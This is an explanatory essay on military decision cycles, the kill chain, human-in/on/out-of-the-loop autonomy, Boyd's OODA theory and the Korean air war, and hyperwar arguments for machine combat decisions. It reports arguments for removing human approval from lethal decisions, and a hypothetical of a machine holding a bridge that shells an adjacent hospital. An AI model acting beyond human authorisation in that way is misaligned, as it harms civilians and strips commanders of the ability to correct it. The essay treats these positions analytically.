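# Machine-speed decision cycles and where military decision authority should sit

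## What is a military decision cycle, and who can hold the authority to decide?

A military decision cycle is the repeated sequence in which a force gathers information, interprets it, chooses what to do and acts. Armies have always had one, whether the people involved were a general reading dispatches or a drone crew watching a screen. Software can now do much of the gathering and interpreting, and some weapons can run through the whole sequence alone. Speed is a large part of the attraction. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among the outcomes it sought, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon is also forming an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The deadline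 for its initial capability is 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a choice that others, or machines, then carry out. Engagement authority is decision authority over whether to fire at a particular target. Armed forces assign these rights by rank and office, and they assume that the holder will have time to use them. Faster decision cycles unsettle that assumption. If a target is exposed for three minutes and the holder needs ten to decide, the force must pass the authority to a person or machine closer to the target, help the holder decide faster, or accept that some targets will escape.

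### The OODA loop and the kill chain

The best-known version of the cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who split it into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Boyd was using the phrase by the mid-1970s. He still described the cycle as a plain sequence of steps in 1989, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*.

Suppose a drone spots a vehicle that looks like a mobile missile launcher. Observing means collecting the drone's video and any other information, such as a radar track or an intercepted radio message. Orienting means working out from that information whether the vehicle is a launcher or a fuel truck, whether its crew is about to fire, and whether the enemy wanted the drone to see it. Deciding means choosing whether to strike the vehicle, watch it or leave it alone. Acting carries out that choice and changes the situation, so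 observing starts again. The vehicle's crew has its own loop, in which they hear the drone, guess that someone has seen them, decide to move, and drive off.

For a strike, armed forces use a more procedural sequence called the kill chain, which runs from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-60*, the US joint targeting manual, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

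For the launcher, "find" produces a detection worth evaluating. To "fix" it, analysts point more sensors at it until they have identified it and located it precisely enough for a weapon, and they estimate how long it will stay vulnerable. In "track", they keep a sensor on it. If the launcher drives into a tunnel and they lose contact, they will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. Most of the deliberation happens in "target". Staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to people nearby, choose a weapon and clear friendly forces out of the way, and then someone with the authority approves the strike. This can take a while because there are so many requirements to satisfy. In "engage", the order goes to a crew, who must receive and understand it before they fire. "Assess"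 begins with a first look at whether the weapon hit and what it did.

The two schemes divide the work differently. Find, fix and track are mostly observing, though identifying the target involves some orienting. The decision to strike is made during "target", and acting starts only with the order in "engage". Half the steps in the kill chain therefore come before anyone approves a strike. Faster deliberation shortens the chain, but so does a better sensor, even if the commander takes just as long to decide.

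Orientation also has no step of its own in the kill chain. Staff compare the launcher with existing guidance, whereas a commander who is orienting might conclude that the guidance is wrong, perhaps because the launcher is a decoy meant to draw out the strike aircraft. The six steps can also overlap. Staff can start on "target" while tracking continues, and under *JP 3-60* a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may take a target through the whole chain with much less coordination and approval.

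### Latency, throughput and tempo

Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, gives the timings of a real kill chain. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike. By 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Some four-fifths of the hour had gone before the bomber turned. (American troops captured Hussein alive that December, so either the sighting was wrong or he had left.)

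Latency is how long one decision takes, and throughput is how many decisions a force can make in a given time. A targeting cell that needs ten minutes for each launcher has a latency of ten minutes and a throughput of six decisions an hour. Ten such cells working in parallel raise throughput to sixty decisions an hour, but latency stays at ten minutes. If twelve launchers roll out at once, a single cell needs two hours to deal with them all, so a shortage of throughput causes delay. A related measure, sensor-to-shooter time, runs from detecting a target to having a weapon crew or system ready to fire at it. Some sources measure until impact instead, which in Baghdad would give about an hour.

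Raise the pace far enough and a force reaches machine speed, at which no human can review each decision before it takes effect.

Tempo is how fast a force completes decision cycles compared with its opponent. Say the launcher's crew needs twenty minutes to set up, fire and leave, and the hunters need twenty-five to strike. The hunters could finish first by cutting their own time to fifteen minutes, or by jamming the crew's radio or blocking the road so that the crew needs thirty. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, complain that enthusiasts for quick decisions forget they can also slow the enemy down.

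### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how involved a person is in a machine's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself, but a person can veto its actions. With a human out of the loop, no person approves or vetoes its actions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) quote a stricter definition from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who uses "out of the loop" to mean that people are unable to intervene. A weapon with a working abort link but nobody at the console falls between Scharre's categories.

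Which phrase applies depends on how people choose to operate a weapon, not just on its hardware. The Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself, and the firm has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final call to engage or abort. That puts the operator in the loop by choice and procedure.

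American policy does not fix a point on this scale either. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, and does not require manual control of it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump had ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, but Oliverio, writing in the middle of that month, still cited the 2023 version. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the phrase about appropriate judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The targeting manual may also have changed. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable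 When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post and so a weak source, dates a revision to April 2026 and quotes its reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would be a human on the loop.

### Level and decider

Arguments about speed often confuse two questions. One is the level of the decision-maker, which could be the head of government, a theatre headquarters (which runs a war across a whole region), a unit in the field, or the weapon itself. The other is whether a person or a machine decides. People use "decentralised" both for a lieutenant who picks her own targets and for a missile that picks its own, but supporting one is very different from supporting the other. Combining the four levels with the two kinds of decision-maker gives eight combinations.

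| Level | A person decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The president rules on a strike whose likely civilian harm exceeds the theatre's limits | Plausible: software orders retaliation on its own reading of warning sensors |
| Theatre headquarters | A theatre commander in Afghanistan approves a target for a squad | Plausible: software ranks targets, assigns a weapon to each and sends the orders without waiting for an officer |
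| Unit | Plausible: a platoon leader whose own drone finds the launcher orders the strike | Plausible: a swarm's shared software divides a column of vehicles among its drones |
| Weapon | A Ukrainian drone operator selects targets on a screen | An Israeli Harpy drone detects an enemy radar and destroys it |

Rules require the person in the top row. Under *JP 3-60*, staff refer the most sensitive strikes to the defence secretary or the president. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that White House policy prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

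Decision authority can move far up the chain of command and still rest with people. In Afghanistan, according to Simonetti and Tripodi, the theatre commander often held approval over targets that squads and platoons then attacked. A person can also decide at the level of the single weapon. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets by hand, although Just Security adds that the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Machines that decide at that level have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Harpy appeared. A more recent example is Russia's V2U, which can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described its use in February 2025.

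AI used at headquarters gets less attention than killer drones. An unnamed official in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* describes staff feeding a list of potential targets to a generative AI system, which ranks them and makes recommendations that people then review. The system only advises in this arrangement, but it would be deciding if a commander let its recommendations go out as orders unless someone objected. Directive 3000.09 would hardly address that change, because it applies only to weapon systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning.

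Each cell describes one decision, and a single strike can involve several. Software on the drone may flag the launcher, a theatre commander may approve the attack, and the missile's seeker may choose the exact point to hit. The question "Who decides?" can therefore be answered only for a specific decision.

### Holding authority, and approving rules

Having the authority to decide is different from carrying out the decision. A pilot who bombs a launcher on orders is carrying out someone else's decision. In its January 2023 summary of its directive, the Department of Defense placed a duty of care separately on those who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct its use and those who operate it.

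A person can also hold the authority to decide and do very little of the deciding. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions." CNN, which reported the remark, noted that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may work. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Oliverio's report of her testimony, the person pressing the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Formal authority establishes who will answer for a strike, but not who or what picked the target.

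A commander can approve a strike on a particular launcher or approve a rule, such as striking any launcher of this type in this valley until midnight. Under a rule, the commander decides before the target appears, so latency drops to the time the weapon needs, and one approval may cover thirty strikes. Giving permission in advance is called predelegation, and *JP 3-60* already advises staff to do as much of the deciding as possible beforehand when targets are fleeting. The drawback is that the commander judges only a description of the target, without assessing the actual vehicle.

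American policy blurs the distinction by allowing a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now attack them one by one, and whether the officer who approved the original group would be responsible for a mistake.

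Armies have long delegated decisions through mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose the means. It descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, which suited a time when no headquarters could send detailed orders throughout a battle. Mission command relies on subordinates understanding the purpose well enough to depart from the plan when the plan no longer serves that purpose, and a weapon with a list of permitted target types has no such understanding.

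### The positions in dispute

One school of thought would let machines at the edge decide (the bottom right of the table). Its best-known version is the idea of "hyperwar", a war in which humans are almost absent from the OODA loop. Proponents argue that if both sides have weapons that react in fractions of a second, any person who must approve each shot will respond too late.

A rival school of thought would concentrate decisions in headquarters that use AI to observe and plan. Hill and Niemi argue that once tactical units consist of robots coordinating with one another at machine speed, a junior officer beside them cannot follow events quickly enough to improve on what they do, so meaningful control moves up the hierarchy. Simonetti and Tripodi also expect the deciding stage to become more centralised, but they consider this dangerous because senior leaders may bypass their staffs and stifle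 the initiative of commanders below them.

The remaining position is that militaries should stop treating speed as the goal. Hill and Niemi also hold this view. They think the American military has become fixated on rapid decisions and has undervalued understanding. Their example is George Custer, who had all the freedom to act that mission command could offer when he was defeated at the Little Bighorn in 1876. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still choose in time to affect the outcome, whether that is a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far from the battle.

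## What did John Boyd claim about speed, and does the Korean air war support it?

Daniels observed in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (2021) that advocates of military AI often describe its advantage as getting through the OODA loop faster than the enemy. John Boyd published almost nothing about the loop. He spread his ideas through long briefings that he changed for each audience. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) transcribes several of them from poor cassette recordings. In the main one, a 1989 talk to Marine officers at Quantico, Virginia, Boyd makes a more qualified claim about speed than people usually attribute to him.

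### From dogfights to a theory of conflict

Boyd had flown F-86 Sabres in the Korean War, and in the 1960s he developed a way to compare fighters by how quickly they could gain energy, meaning height or speed. Slightly East of New (2010) gives the formula in a set of slides on his ideas:

P = (T − D) / W × S

T is thrust, D is drag, W is weight and S is speed. When thrust exceeds drag, P is positive and the aircraft can climb or accelerate. A hard turn increases drag, which can make P negative, and the pilot then has to give up height or speed. The historian Michael Hankins points out that an engineer at Douglas had produced almost the same equations in 1954. Boyd added the comparison between aircraft, laying one fighter's curves over another's to show where each had the advantage.

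He then worked on two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. Several teams had computer simulations of air combat, and Boyd made each team name the better aircraft before anyone ran the flight data. Their predictions were only partly right. The simulations had left out how the test pilots threw energy away in a hard turn and then quickly got it back. Boyd called these switches "fast transients" in a briefing of August 1976. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) reports that on the next chart he began to turn the idea into a general rule about winning.

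By 1989 Boyd had expanded his rule into a step-by-step account of how speed defeats an adversary. To win, he told the Marines, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm" than the adversary, or better still get inside his loop. The adversary then acts on an outdated picture of events. Boyd called the gap between the picture and the events a mismatch. While the adversary is still taking in one event, the faster side has moved on to another, so the adversary "falls back further and further". If his life is at stake, he starts "coming unglued". People in his unit pass their doubts to one another, and the group breaks up in panic.

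A slower side falls further and further behind only if something carries over from one cycle to the next. If one pilot needs four seconds for each cycle and his opponent needs six, the slower pilot acts on a picture six seconds old in the tenth cycle just as in the first, provided he looks afresh each time. In a dogfight, the loss of position carries over. Boyd described a MiG-15 attacking a Sabre from behind. The Sabre turns one way, then flips the other way before the MiG has finished following, and keeps doing so until the MiG slides out in front of the Sabre's guns. Each late response costs the MiG pilot some position that he does not get back. Unfinished work can carry over in the same way in an office. Boyd asked one officer to imagine a boss who hands him a second task halfway through the first, then a third, and still wants all of them. The officer would be getting work faster than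 he could finish it, and he would also be afraid. An opponent who can drop old tasks, or break off and start again, need not collapse.

"I can be slow as long as I slow his down even more," Boyd said, and he gave the guerrillas in Vietnam as an example. They moved slowly, but he thought they still had the faster tempo because the American forces were blundering about and could not keep up. He also thought deception and ambiguity would work as well as speed.

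### Orientation and the late diagram

Boyd later went beyond the plain four-step sequence. On 28 June 1995, less than two years before he died, he produced a diagram that puts orientation at the centre, according to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*.

Air University's *Errata*, which corrects a misprinted copy of Boyd's diagram, gives the diagram's labels. Observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and feedback from earlier decisions and actions. These feed forward into orientation, where five factors interact: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis", which means taking ideas apart and recombining them. Orientation leads to a decision, which Boyd also labelled a hypothesis, and then to an action, which he also labelled a test. Two other arrows, both marked "implicit guidance and control", run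 from orientation directly to observation and to action.

The first of those two arrows means that what people already believe affects what they look for and notice. The second means that a practised person can act without making a separate decision. Boyd compared this to driving. A learner works through each step in order, while an experienced driver steers and holds a conversation. The experienced driver is faster mainly because he can skip the separate decision, rather than because he has sped up all four stages.

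The diagram also shows how speed can hurt. Boyd told the Marines that a well-deceived adversary might have "a fast OODA loop" and still misread events. Such an adversary would simply make his mistakes sooner. Boyd was already calling orientation the most important part of the loop before 1995, in a briefing whose last known printing dates from May 1987, now available as *Organic Design for Command and Control* (Boyd, 2026).

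### An argument against the giant network

*Organic Design* is Boyd's answer to who should decide. It opens with a list of American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon, the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, and two command exercises called Nifty Nugget and Proud Spirit. Boyd complained that the institutional response was to buy more sensors, computers, displays and satellites and tie them into "one giant fully informed, fully capable" system, which he thought made matters worse. In his telling, the staffs in Nifty Nugget had never worked together and were too busy following checklists to respond to events. The organisers then wrote more elaborate procedures for Proud Spirit, which fell apart even faster.

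Boyd instead wanted a group of people who had been through the same varied situations together. They would come to see things in similar ways and trust one another, so each could predict what the others would do without being told. This saves the time spent on orders and reports. It also lets juniors act on their own initiative while still serving the commander's purpose, much as in mission command. Boyd eventually rejected the phrase "command and control" as a "top-down mentality" that stifles people's ability to deal with uncertainty, and proposed "appreciation and leadership" in its place.

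Boyd wanted commanders to know what was going on below them. His model was the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish, who in the 1967 war flew between units by helicopter, listened in on their radio networks and sent staff officers in half-tracks to follow two of his divisions. This once allowed him to correct an entirely false impression forming at a subordinate's headquarters. At Quantico, Boyd described the principle as one chain of command going down and many independent channels of information coming up.

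Boyd's work therefore offers weak support for a faster central network or for weapons that decide alone, because the speed he had in mind came from people who knew each other well. "Machines don't fight wars," he told the Marines. He died in 1997, and these briefings do not settle whether software could ever supply the kind of shared understanding he meant. He also did not test the design. He compared Gavish and a few other successes with failures such as the tightly controlled British attack on the Somme in 1916, which illustrates the argument but leaves out tightly controlled operations that worked.

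### The Sabre and the MiG

The Korean air war looked like better evidence because it came with numbers. By the usual measures, the Soviet-built MiG-15 was a better aircraft than the American F-86 Sabre. It climbed and accelerated faster, which are the abilities Boyd's own formula measures, and it was better in a sustained turn. Yet the US Air Force reported that Sabres had destroyed ten MiGs for each Sabre lost. According to Robinson in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Boyd put the ratio at 11 to 1 in 1977 and did not think better American training was enough to explain it.

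Boyd used the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop to explain the Sabre's kill ratio against the MiG. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a wider view, so he observed more and oriented better. Its hydraulic controls worked like power steering, so he could act on a decision sooner and keep reversing direction until the MiG overshot. Boyd argued that these two modest features gave the Sabre a large advantage in tempo, which led to its kills.

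The 10:1 ratio has not held up. Robinson, an Australian officer and historian, repeated it in a 2021 book attacking Boyd, then withdrew it after Hankins corrected him. Robinson then collected other writers' estimates. Walter Kross, an American air force officer, challenged the ratio in 1985. Later figures come from the historian Kenneth Werrell, from Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, and from Thomas McKelvey Cleaver.

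| Estimate by | Period or opponent | MiG-15s destroyed per F-86 lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kross | June 1950 to December 1952 | 4.9 |
| Kross | Last six months of the war | 20 |
| Werrell | Whole war | 8.2 |
| Werrell | 1953 | 13 |
| Dildy and Thompson | Whole war | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson | Two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson | All other MiG-15 units | 9.07 |
| Cleaver | Whole war | 1.1 to 1.5 |

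The whole-war estimates differ so much because the counts of MiG kills and Sabre losses are both uncertain. Cleaver found that by 1952 the Air Force was accepting gun-camera film as proof of a kill even when nobody had seen the MiG go down. A Sabre that returned damaged and never flew again did not count as a combat loss. The Air Force attributed only 110 of its 224 lost Sabres to enemy action, a share that the Russian historian Igor Seidov finds suspiciously low. If all 224 were combat losses, any ratio that uses 110 would fall by about half. Michael Napier, another historian of the air war, declines to give a corrected figure.

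Dildy and Thompson's numbers are the most useful for testing Boyd's explanation because they separate the opponents. Robinson does not spell this out, but for the ratios of 1.4 and 9.07 to average 5.8, the two elite divisions must have inflicted about 42% of the Sabre losses while suffering only about 10% of the MiG losses.

Against the best Soviet pilots, the Sabre's kill ratio was close to even, at 1.4 to 1. The Sabre had the same canopy and controls against every opponent, so if these produced the kills, the ratio should have been high against everyone who flew the MiG-15. If the best Soviet pilots were about as good as the Americans, 1.4 is a rough estimate of what the Sabre's features and every other American advantage in those fights were worth together. If the Soviet pilots were better, the aircraft must have been worth more than that.

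Part of the improvement after the elite divisions left early in 1952 may reflect better Sabres, which would favour Boyd. The later F-86E and F-86F had more responsive hydraulic controls than the F-86A. But better controls would have had to multiply the ratio more than sixfold to explain the whole improvement. Kross's figures support the same conclusion as Dildy and Thompson's, though less clearly. He dates the jump from 4.9 to 20 to the departure of Soviet pilots in January 1953, whereas Robinson says the Soviets began withdrawing their MiGs only after Stalin died in March.

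### What else could have produced the kills

Experience is the obvious candidate explanation. American pilots generally had more of it, and the Soviets made their shortage worse by rotating whole units. When the two elite divisions went home, their replacements, the 97th and 190th divisions, had no veterans to teach them and had to learn from their own mistakes.

Some MiGs may have been lost because of a fault in the aircraft, which the Russians called *valezhka*. At very high speed a MiG could become unstable, flip over and go into a spin. A 1955 University of Chicago study found that the Air Force had credited many kills to Sabre pilots who never opened fire, because the MiG pilot had lost control and crashed or bailed out. Robinson thinks *valezhka* probably explains many of these cases, and therefore that they have nothing to do with the loop. That is less clear than he allows, because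 a frightened pilot with a Sabre behind him is more likely to push his aircraft past its limits, which would be close to what Boyd meant by coming unglued. The kill totals cannot show how often fear contributed to the loss of control.

The airfield ambushes are harder to fit into Boyd's account, because a pilot hit during takeoff has not been through several rounds of move and countermove. Sabre pilots crossed into China, often against their orders, and waited above the runways for MiGs that were taking off or landing. According to Seidov, almost half the MiGs that the 97th and 190th divisions lost between January and August 1952 were lost during takeoff or landing.

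Soviet secrecy helped the Americans too. Moscow did not want its pilots captured, so it forbade them to cross the coast or go near the front line. Damaged Sabres could therefore escape by flying out to sea. This reduced American losses, which raised the kill ratio regardless of how well either pilot had fought.

Boyd's own tour would not have made him doubt the official figure. He arrived on 27 March 1953, when the war was nearly over, Sabres had become far more numerous, and the remaining Soviet pilots were avoiding fights. He flew 29 missions as a wingman, whose job was to protect the leader, and never fired his guns in combat. By contrast, Dick Becker, who flew Sabres in 1951, remembered the first year as a draw.

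### Could any result count against the loop?

A defender of Boyd can accept all these revisions by arguing that skilled pilots orient faster. In 1989 Boyd himself counted better American training as part of the Sabre pilots' better orientation. On this view, the elite Soviet divisions were harder to beat than their replacements because the elite pilots had faster decision loops, so the gap between 1.4 and 9.07 supports the theory.

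This saves Boyd's theory by giving up his original explanation. Success is now attributed mainly to training, which Boyd had thought insufficient, rather than to the canopy and the controls. The theory also becomes very hard to refute, because if orientation includes everything that makes a pilot good, whoever wins can be said to have had the better loop.

Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* imagines two sides, A and B, where B's loops are inherently faster but A can monitor how B is orienting and keeps the initiative. It argues that Boyd would have said A had the quicker loop. The example implies that understanding how the enemy is thinking is worth more than raw speed, which someone could test by checking before a fight which side has the better intelligence. But if "quicker" just means "had the initiative", it is no discovery that the quicker side tends to control the fight.

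The theory can be tested only if someone measures the loops before the fighting starts. A researcher could time each pilot's response to an opponent's reversal, then check whether those times predict the winner among pilots with similar flying hours and aircraft. The Korean ratios don't measure these response times. Boyd knew the value of this kind of test, since he had made the simulation teams commit themselves before they saw the flight data.

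Boyd also denied that the loop came from Korea. In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, who taught at the US Army's staff college, wrote that it was founded on combat between the MiG-15 and the F-86. Boyd wrote "No" in the margin of his copy and added that the loop came from "anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests of YF-16/17". Brown and Osinga reproduce the note and fault Robinson's book for repeating the Korean story. The 1989 talk supports them, because Boyd says in it that he didn't see what had made the F-86 better until after the prototype tests.

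If that is right, discrediting the 10:1 ratio removes an example of the theory but does not affect where the theory came from. The example was, however, a large part of why people found the theory persuasive. Robinson finds that it is the most prominent example in Boyd's 1978 briefing and in several of the books that made the loop famous. The strategist Colin Gray cited the ratio when he credited Boyd with finding "the essential logic of success in battle".

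The prototype tests are also narrow evidence for such a broad theory. As Boyd described them, they showed that a pilot gains from being able to change energy quickly, but they could not show that confusion spreads through an army until it collapses. He drew his evidence for that from history, using what he called "snapshots" because he could not cover all of it. Hankins describes the examples in the early briefing as carefully picked. Examples chosen that way include few cases in which the faster side lost, so they cannot show how often that happens.

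### From two pilots to an army

In a dogfight, each pilot runs the whole loop alone. Daniels doubts that the loop applies much beyond this setting. An army has thousands of people working in interdependent loops of different lengths. A drone crew may update its picture every few seconds while the staff revises its plan once a day, and it is unclear which is the army's loop, or what it would mean for an enemy to get inside it. Daniels adds that larger systems have more weak points. If a sensor report is false, a force that prizes rapid action will spread the error before anyone has checked it.

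Two opposing organisations may have different aims. The MiGs' main task in Korea was to stop American bombers, and on most days their pilots chose not to fight the Sabres. Cleaver judges that the Soviets stopped the Americans from bombing North Korea at will. China rotated its MiG units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, and accepted the losses. Within four years its small force of trainees had become a large air force with jets. A Chinese squadron could lose its dogfights, and on Boyd's account the contest of decision loops too, and still do what its government had sent it to do.

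In *Organic Design*, Boyd warned that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and finally to chaos. The shared orientation he recommended was meant to prevent this by letting many people act quickly without waiting for one another. Such an orientation takes a long time to build, and Boyd praised the German army of the Second World War for replacing whole units instead of individuals, so that men who were used to one another stayed together. In Korea the Soviets also replaced whole units, but the new divisions did badly because nobody in them had fought Sabres before.

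## Why do hyperwar theorists want machines to take combat decisions?

John Allen and Amir Husain expect speed to come from taking people out of most decisions, whereas Boyd thought it came from people who knew and trusted one another. They set out the idea in a 2017 U.S. Naval Institute article, *On Hyperwar*. Allen is a retired Marine general who commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan. Husain founded and ran an AI company, SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board, so both had a stake in armed forces buying AI.

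They do not set out their case formally, but it comes to this:

1. Machines decide faster than people and do not tire.
2. Anyone can copy software onto cheap hardware, so a force need never run short of decision-makers.
3. A force with that much capacity to decide can coordinate many actions at once and overwhelm a slower enemy.
4. Rivals will adopt the same systems.
5. Therefore a force that keeps a person in each decision will lose.

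A human pilot takes years to train, and that skill is lost when the pilot dies. A military can copy a neural network trained to fly one drone onto a thousand drones, and when the enemy shoots one down, the military loses only the hardware. That is why Allen and Husain write of an "infinite supply" of decision-making.

The third premise is about concentration. A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger at one place for as long as the fight there lasts. To gain this advantage, planners must predict how quickly the enemy can reinforce that place, choose targets and time each unit's arrival. Software could do this repeatedly, gathering drones for a strike and scattering them before the enemy responds.

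### The destroyer captain

Allen and Husain illustrate the argument with two fictional attacks on an American destroyer. In the first, set in January 2018, an undetected cyber attack cripples the ship's sensors and locks the crew out of its defences. A swarm of autonomous weapons then attacks in waves. The sailors regain control of some defences but cannot react in the seconds they have, and the wounded captain orders them to abandon ship.

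The second attack comes in May 2027. This time the ship's AI blocks the intrusion within microseconds, infers that something larger is coming, warns the fleet and calls the crew to battle stations. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks his weapons and launches the "antiswarm batteries" with a sweep of his hand. These release autonomous drones that fight the incoming swarm without further orders. The ship takes three blasts and loses some of its crew, but it survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that people had put the ship at risk nearly every time they had to act.

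The two scenes don't fairly compare human and machine decisions, because the first ship was also blind and largely disarmed. A captain who could decide in a microsecond would probably still have lost the ship. A comparison that isolated the effect of speed would give both ships the same sensors and drones, with a crew approving every shot on only one of them.

The captain in the second scene also has a good deal of authority. His superiors gave it to him in advance because the threat level was high (predelegation), and he launches the defence himself. The drones decide only which incoming weapons to attack and how. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the US National Defense University, calls this "conditional autonomy", in which machines select and act within a defined mission and humans exercise their authority earlier, through design and authorisation.

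Allen and Husain do not want headquarters to step back either. They predict that a strategic commander will draw on sensors across a whole theatre, and will understand events better and direct forces faster than any predecessor could. That commander might still be slower than dispersed units. So their premises, even if all true, show only that machines should take the fastest decisions. The person who authorises the machines to act could still be a captain, a theatre commander or a president.

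### Can senior commanders keep control?

Two years earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had taken a firmer view on which level of command makes decisions. He observed that satellite links and remote sensors had let generals and politicians intervene in small tactical actions. He expected AI to reverse this, because it would act "too quickly for senior command to control". A machine that decides on the spot avoids the delay of consulting a superior, the risk of a distorted message and a link the enemy can attack.

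Payne saw a drawback in letting machines take combat decisions. Commanders have to set the machine's goals in advance, but people often learn how much they will sacrifice for an objective only once the fighting has begun. A machine ordered to hold a bridge might shell the hospital beside it, even if the government would rather lose the bridge. A person in the loop could correct the machine, and Payne accepted the delay where it would mean losing only a robot. But he thought pausing was a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines do not wait.

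The two accounts differ mainly over communications. *On Hyperwar* describes a commander who can see the whole theatre, which requires data from every sensor in it, whereas Payne expects the links to be slow and vulnerable. Allen and Husain themselves give jamming as a reason not to pilot drones remotely, but jamming could also block the data their commander needs.

In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, which prompted similar ideas in China. The Chinese military held high-level seminars about the match, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017). Some Chinese military thinkers anticipated a battlefield "singularity," a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. People would stay "on the loop," keeping ultimate authority, while machines made the individual decisions.

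Kania doubted that there was a consensus behind this. Chinese commanders like to centralise decisions, and some use modern communications to bypass the chain of command and direct units themselves. Officers who distrust their subordinates might welcome software that replaces those subordinates, or might be just as unwilling to give software discretion. She thought a rapid move to full autonomy was unlikely. According to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), the Chinese military's newspaper has since suggested that autonomous decision-making may struggle in fluid combat.

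### The person at the "decide" step

More recent writers focus on the "decide" step of the loop. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 argued that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. Suppose software cuts observing and orienting from eight minutes to almost nothing, but an officer still needs two minutes to decide. The cycle cannot take less than two minutes, however good the software becomes. An enemy that lets machines decide avoids that limit, though physical delays such as a missile's flight time still slow both sides.

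The piece applies this only to certain decisions, starting with cyber defence. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Michael Raska is similarly specific in RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), where his main example of a decision that would bypass people is intercepting hypersonic missiles under rules set in advance.

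Hill and Gerras, of the US Army War College, go further and call lethal AI that acts without human intervention "probably inevitable". They expect overloaded officers to start approving decisions in bundles, which would put them on the loop while they still claimed to be in it. This is compatible with Hill's earlier argument, made with Niemi, that control would move up the hierarchy, because that argument concerns the level of command at which decisions are made rather than whether a human or a machine makes them.

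Frank Kendall has made two different arguments, one about speed and one about the quality of decisions. In December 2023, when he was US Air Force secretary, he said "If the human is in the loop, you will lose", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could supervise, but said that trying to intervene would mean losing. By July 2026 he was arguing that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the AI should do it, provided that testing has given people confidence in it (Military Times, *Let the AI do it*, 2026). Unlike the argument about speed, this would justify using a machine even when a person had an hour to decide. Kendall has also worked in the arms industry, as a vice-president of Raytheon and a director of Leidos.

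### From missile defence to campaign planning

The claim that machines decide faster is best supported in missile defence. Breaking Defense (2024) noted that the Patriot and Aegis systems have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, adds the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which people can oversee but cannot match for speed.

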